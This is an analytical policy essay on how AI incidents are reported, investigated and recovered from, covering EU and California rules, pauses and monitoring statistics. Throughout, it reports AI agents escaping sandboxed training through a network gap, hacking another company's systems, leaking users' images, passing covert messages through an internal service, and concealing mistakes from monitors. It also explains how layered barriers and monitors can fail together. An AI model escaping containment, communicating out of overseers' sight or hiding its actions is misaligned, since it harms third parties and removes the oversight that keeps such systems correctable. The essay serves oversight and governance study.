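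The amendment also changed who receives some of the reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it will generally report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office can also inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI used by the police and border agencies (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

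Under the Commission's guidance, a breach of fundamental-rights law must be reported only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. A credit-scoring system that excludes residents of certain neighbourhoods would qualify. The Dutch childcare risk model probably would have too, because it raised the scores of applicants without Dutch citizenship. A single family's wrongly stopped benefit would not qualify. This threshold spares regulators many minor reports, but it could also delay the warning, because a fault that affects thousands of people may first look like a series of individual mistakes.

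Article 73 doesn't cover general-purpose models as such. A separate rule already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The public will see little of these reports. Article 73 requires them to be sent to authorities but doesn't require publication. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and is due to publish anonymised summaries from January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, which helps safety, but customers can't adjust their trust in a product based on a report they never see. Regulators could publish the cause of each incident and the progress of the repair without revealing technical details.

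Nobody was hurt on 20 September, so SB 53 would have applied only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI made the incident public anyway. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common, explicit standards for disclosure.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which several governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, is a small step towards coordinating responses to AI incidents. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines. Alerts between companies could still help them find a fault their systems share before it does more harm.

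### Finding the same defect elsewhere

The incidents of summer 2026 involved models from several companies, but the common factor may have been faulty test configuration rather than the models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, caused by badly configured network isolation in tests with an outside partner. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

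These reports give a laboratory that hires outside testers a strong reason to check its own test environments. Someone who uses Claude to edit letters can learn much less from them, because the product doesn't run in such an environment.

Systems inside one company can share a defect too. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for each other on an internal service meant for storing software packages. Fixing one agent's environment would have left the same route open to every other agent connected to the service.

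An operator that names other affected systems too early can give attackers a list of targets or damage a supplier that later proves blameless. Silence is also harmful, because people tend to assume that other algorithms share the fault of the one that failed. The operator could privately warn other users of the faulty component and give them a fixed time to repair it before naming the component in public.

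### Compensation and independent investigation

Some harm can't be undone with a refund. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet. Before any compensation, those users would need to know which images had leaked and where, and to have someone remove them.

An operator that compensates people with money has to choose between paying quickly and assessing each loss exactly. The Dutch government assessed its victims' cases in full, and most received only the fixed minimum. An operator could pay the minimum at once and assess only the claims for more. Lawyers may advise against admitting anything that could increase the compensation owed, including details that other operators need to fix their own systems. A law could reduce this risk by stating that an early payment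 or safety notice is not an admission of liability.

Officials can mislead independent investigators who do not see the evidence for themselves, as they misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt. An investigator of an AI incident needs access to the logs, the model and the staff, and the freedom to publish conclusions the operator dislikes.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser, and the evaluation group METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published their own reports on the incident. Outside scrutiny like this is better than an internal review alone, but an operator that lets investigators in voluntarily can usually also decide what they see, and may refuse next time.

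Giving outside investigators a copy of a dangerous model creates a security risk, because that copy could be stolen. They could work on the operator's premises instead, as long as the operator can't edit the logs before the investigators arrive.

### Conditions for return

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and completing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but the company did not announce it until 25 September.

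The November 2026 document OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company now handles models from training to release. During training, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet consider a model's own good behaviour a sufficient safeguard. The main changes, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, are:

- It blocked the DNS route in two independent layers.
- Frontier models train without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a restricted workspace, a separate virtual machine and a boundary around the whole network.
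- Software monitors everything these models produce, and stops the work automatically if one reaches the internet.
- Groups of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers.

Several barriers protect better than one only if they don't fail together. If each of three barriers independently stopped 90% of escape attempts, one in a thousand would get through. But if all three had the same mistake in their settings, an attempt that exploited it would get through every time. This is a good reason to have outsiders test the barriers, because the models that test them at OpenAI come from the same company that built the barriers and may miss the same mistakes it did.

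OpenAI's previous attempt to resume work safely is a reason for caution. After the Hugging Face incident, the company halted some training for two weeks and checked each piece of research before restarting it. It announced its improvements on 18 August, and the next escape came 33 days later, in September. That incident was less serious, but Kahn reasonably concluded that the earlier improvements had not been enough.

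Outsiders could verify only parts of the company's account.

| OpenAI's statement | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|
| The agent questioned a public chatbot | The chatbot's operator may have records of the questions |
| Training and evaluation stopped until 1 October | They would need OpenAI's computing records |
| The DNS gap is closed | They would need to test the training environment |
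| A stop order works within 35 seconds | They could order a stop without warning and time it |

They also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported everything. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't replied to Kahn's questions about this by the time the article appeared. Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI didn't confirm this either, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its site.

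OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions. An internal safety group can review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither is a regulator. Boeing, by contrast, had to satisfy the FAA before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had already criticised this kind of self-assessment for releases of new models, describing it as a company "grading its own homework".

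OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that public institutions test models before release and support independent assessments. Tests before release would have come too late for the September incident, which happened during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addresses that stage more directly. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. For this to work as the FAA's approval did, someone outside the company would have to read the documents and be able to refuse permission to continue.

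### General halt, targeted halt or continued operation

How many systems to switch off after an incident depends on how likely the others are to share the fault, how much harm it would do and what people would lose while the systems are off. Suppose a benefits agency finds a defect in one program and estimates a 30% chance that a second program shares it. With the defect, the second program would cause €50,000 of harm a day, so the expected harm from leaving it on is €15,000 a day. Switching it off would do less harm, costing claimants €10,000 a day in late payments.

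| Choice for the second program | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|
| Keep running it unchanged | 30% × €50,000 = €15,000 |
| Switch it off | €10,000 |
| Add checks that cost €2,000 and prevent 80% of the harm | 30% × €10,000 + €2,000 = €5,000 |
| Add the same checks, but they prevent only 30% | 30% × €35,000 + €2,000 = €12,500 |

Safeguards are the best choice here if they prevent at least 47% of the harm, but an agency can't know whether they do unless it has tested them. If the second program had less than a 20% chance of sharing the defect, leaving it unchanged would be better than switching it off.

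A general halt makes most sense when nobody knows how far a fault extends, or when the harm could be irreversible. Both conditions applied to some degree in September. The gap was in OpenAI's network controls, so other capable models might have used it, and nobody can undo a model's actions once they have affected someone else's computer. The halt applied across research, but ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running.

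Once the cause is known, a targeted halt can give nearly the same protection as a full one with less disruption. Australia's pause in automated welfare claims probably lengthened waits for payments that people were entitled to, and a halt in AI research can also delay safety work. In August OpenAI gave safety research priority when moving projects into more secure environments. But a targeted halt relies on a correct diagnosis, often made by the people who missed the fault.

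The case for keeping a system running with safeguards is strongest when people depend on it and tested checks can act quickly, as price bands do in share trading. Such checks also use resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitored. Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but by September its chief executive was calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

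Companies also worry about stopping alone while competitors continue. President Trump made a similar argument about countries, rejecting "putting on brakes" because he believed America was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Agreeing to slow down together also has risks. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's support for Anthropic's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A rule that applied to every developer in a country would avoid both problems there, but those developers would still face competition from abroad.

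### What the 2026 polls measure

In 2026, 57% of Americans told pollsters that AI was bad for society. A CBS poll found more support for slowing its development than for stopping it, which suggests that many people who worry about AI don't want to reject it entirely. They may still disagree about what to slow down, for how long, and who should decide.

The 57% comes from a question about AI as a whole, so it should not be treated as the effect of OpenAI's escaped agents. People worried about their jobs or their children's schoolwork could have given the same answer without having heard of Hugging Face. Several companies also had incidents within a few months of each other that year, so even a sudden rise would be hard to trace to any one incident.

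To estimate one incident's effect, pollsters would need to ask the same question shortly before and after it, preferably including people who hadn't heard the news. Even then, with two polls of 1,000 people each and a result near 57%, they could not easily distinguish a change smaller than about four percentage points from chance. They could detect smaller shifts by questioning the same people each time.

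Distrust of AI can grow along with its use. If 57% of people think AI is bad for society and 60% use it, at least 17% must do both. Holding that view while using AI can be consistent. A job applicant may use a chatbot to write a cover letter because other applicants do, while believing that chatbots have made hiring worse. An employee may have to use whatever AI tool the employer has bought. Someone may trust an assistant to summarise a meeting but not want an AI system to decide benefit claims.

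### Monitoring after the return

Better monitoring can make a repaired system look worse. Suppose a company's AI agents misbehave 50 times in a month and its software detects 20% of the cases, or 10. After a repair, the agents misbehave only 25 times, but new software detects 80% of the cases, or 20. Reported incidents have doubled even though the agents misbehave half as often.

OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents since it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The public can't tell from that number alone whether OpenAI's agents were getting worse or the company was looking harder. If people punish every increase in reports, operators have a reason to look less. To avoid this, a company should publish the number of incidents, how many runs it monitored, and what share of planted failures its software caught.

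In some of the incidents OpenAI disclosed, models hid mistakes or left instructions for concealing what they had done. Planted tests should therefore include attempts at concealment. Otherwise, a monitor that catches only open misbehaviour would appear more reliable than it is.

### Measures of calibrated recovery

Trust should return only as far as the system's performance has improved, so measuring whether the two match requires evidence about both the system and the people who depend on it.

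| Measure | What calibrated recovery would look like |
|---|---|
| Repeat failures per 100,000 uses | The rate falls before trust rises |
| Share of incidents that the operator finds first | It grows, and outsiders find few that the operator missed |
| Time from an incident to notice | Affected people hear within days |
| Unannounced stop drills | Almost every stop works within the promised time |
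| Appeals and audits | Wrong decisions get corrected, and the error rate falls |
| Trust in repaired and unrepaired systems | People who know the difference trust the repaired one more |
| Use by informed people with a real alternative | It returns after the repair, not merely after the news fades |

The last two measures matter most for distinguishing calibrated trust from trust that returns because people forget the failure. Researchers could describe two systems to the same people, one that passed 98 of 100 stop drills and another that passed 70. If 60% trusted the first and 59% trusted the second, good publicity might have raised trust in both, but hardly anyone would be using the drill results. A wide gap in trust between the two systems would be encouraging even if average trust were still low.

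Each measure can mislead on its own. An operator could find nearly all of its incidents itself because nobody else has access to the system. Customers could return because a competitor raised its prices. A company that knows the date of a stop drill can prepare for it, so an outside body should choose the date.

Rare failures also take a long time to rule out. As a rule of thumb, if a system completes n independent uses without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Anthropic found three escapes in about 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. To be reasonably sure that a repair brought the rate below that, testers would need about 141,000 runs without an escape, which could be far more than the system completes in a few weeks.

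The calculation assumes that the system and its tasks stay the same, but developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. A new model may approach a task in a way the old one never did, so part of the old record no longer applies. After each major change, the operator would have to repeat the tests, and the public would have good reason to wait for the results before trusting the new model as much as the old one.
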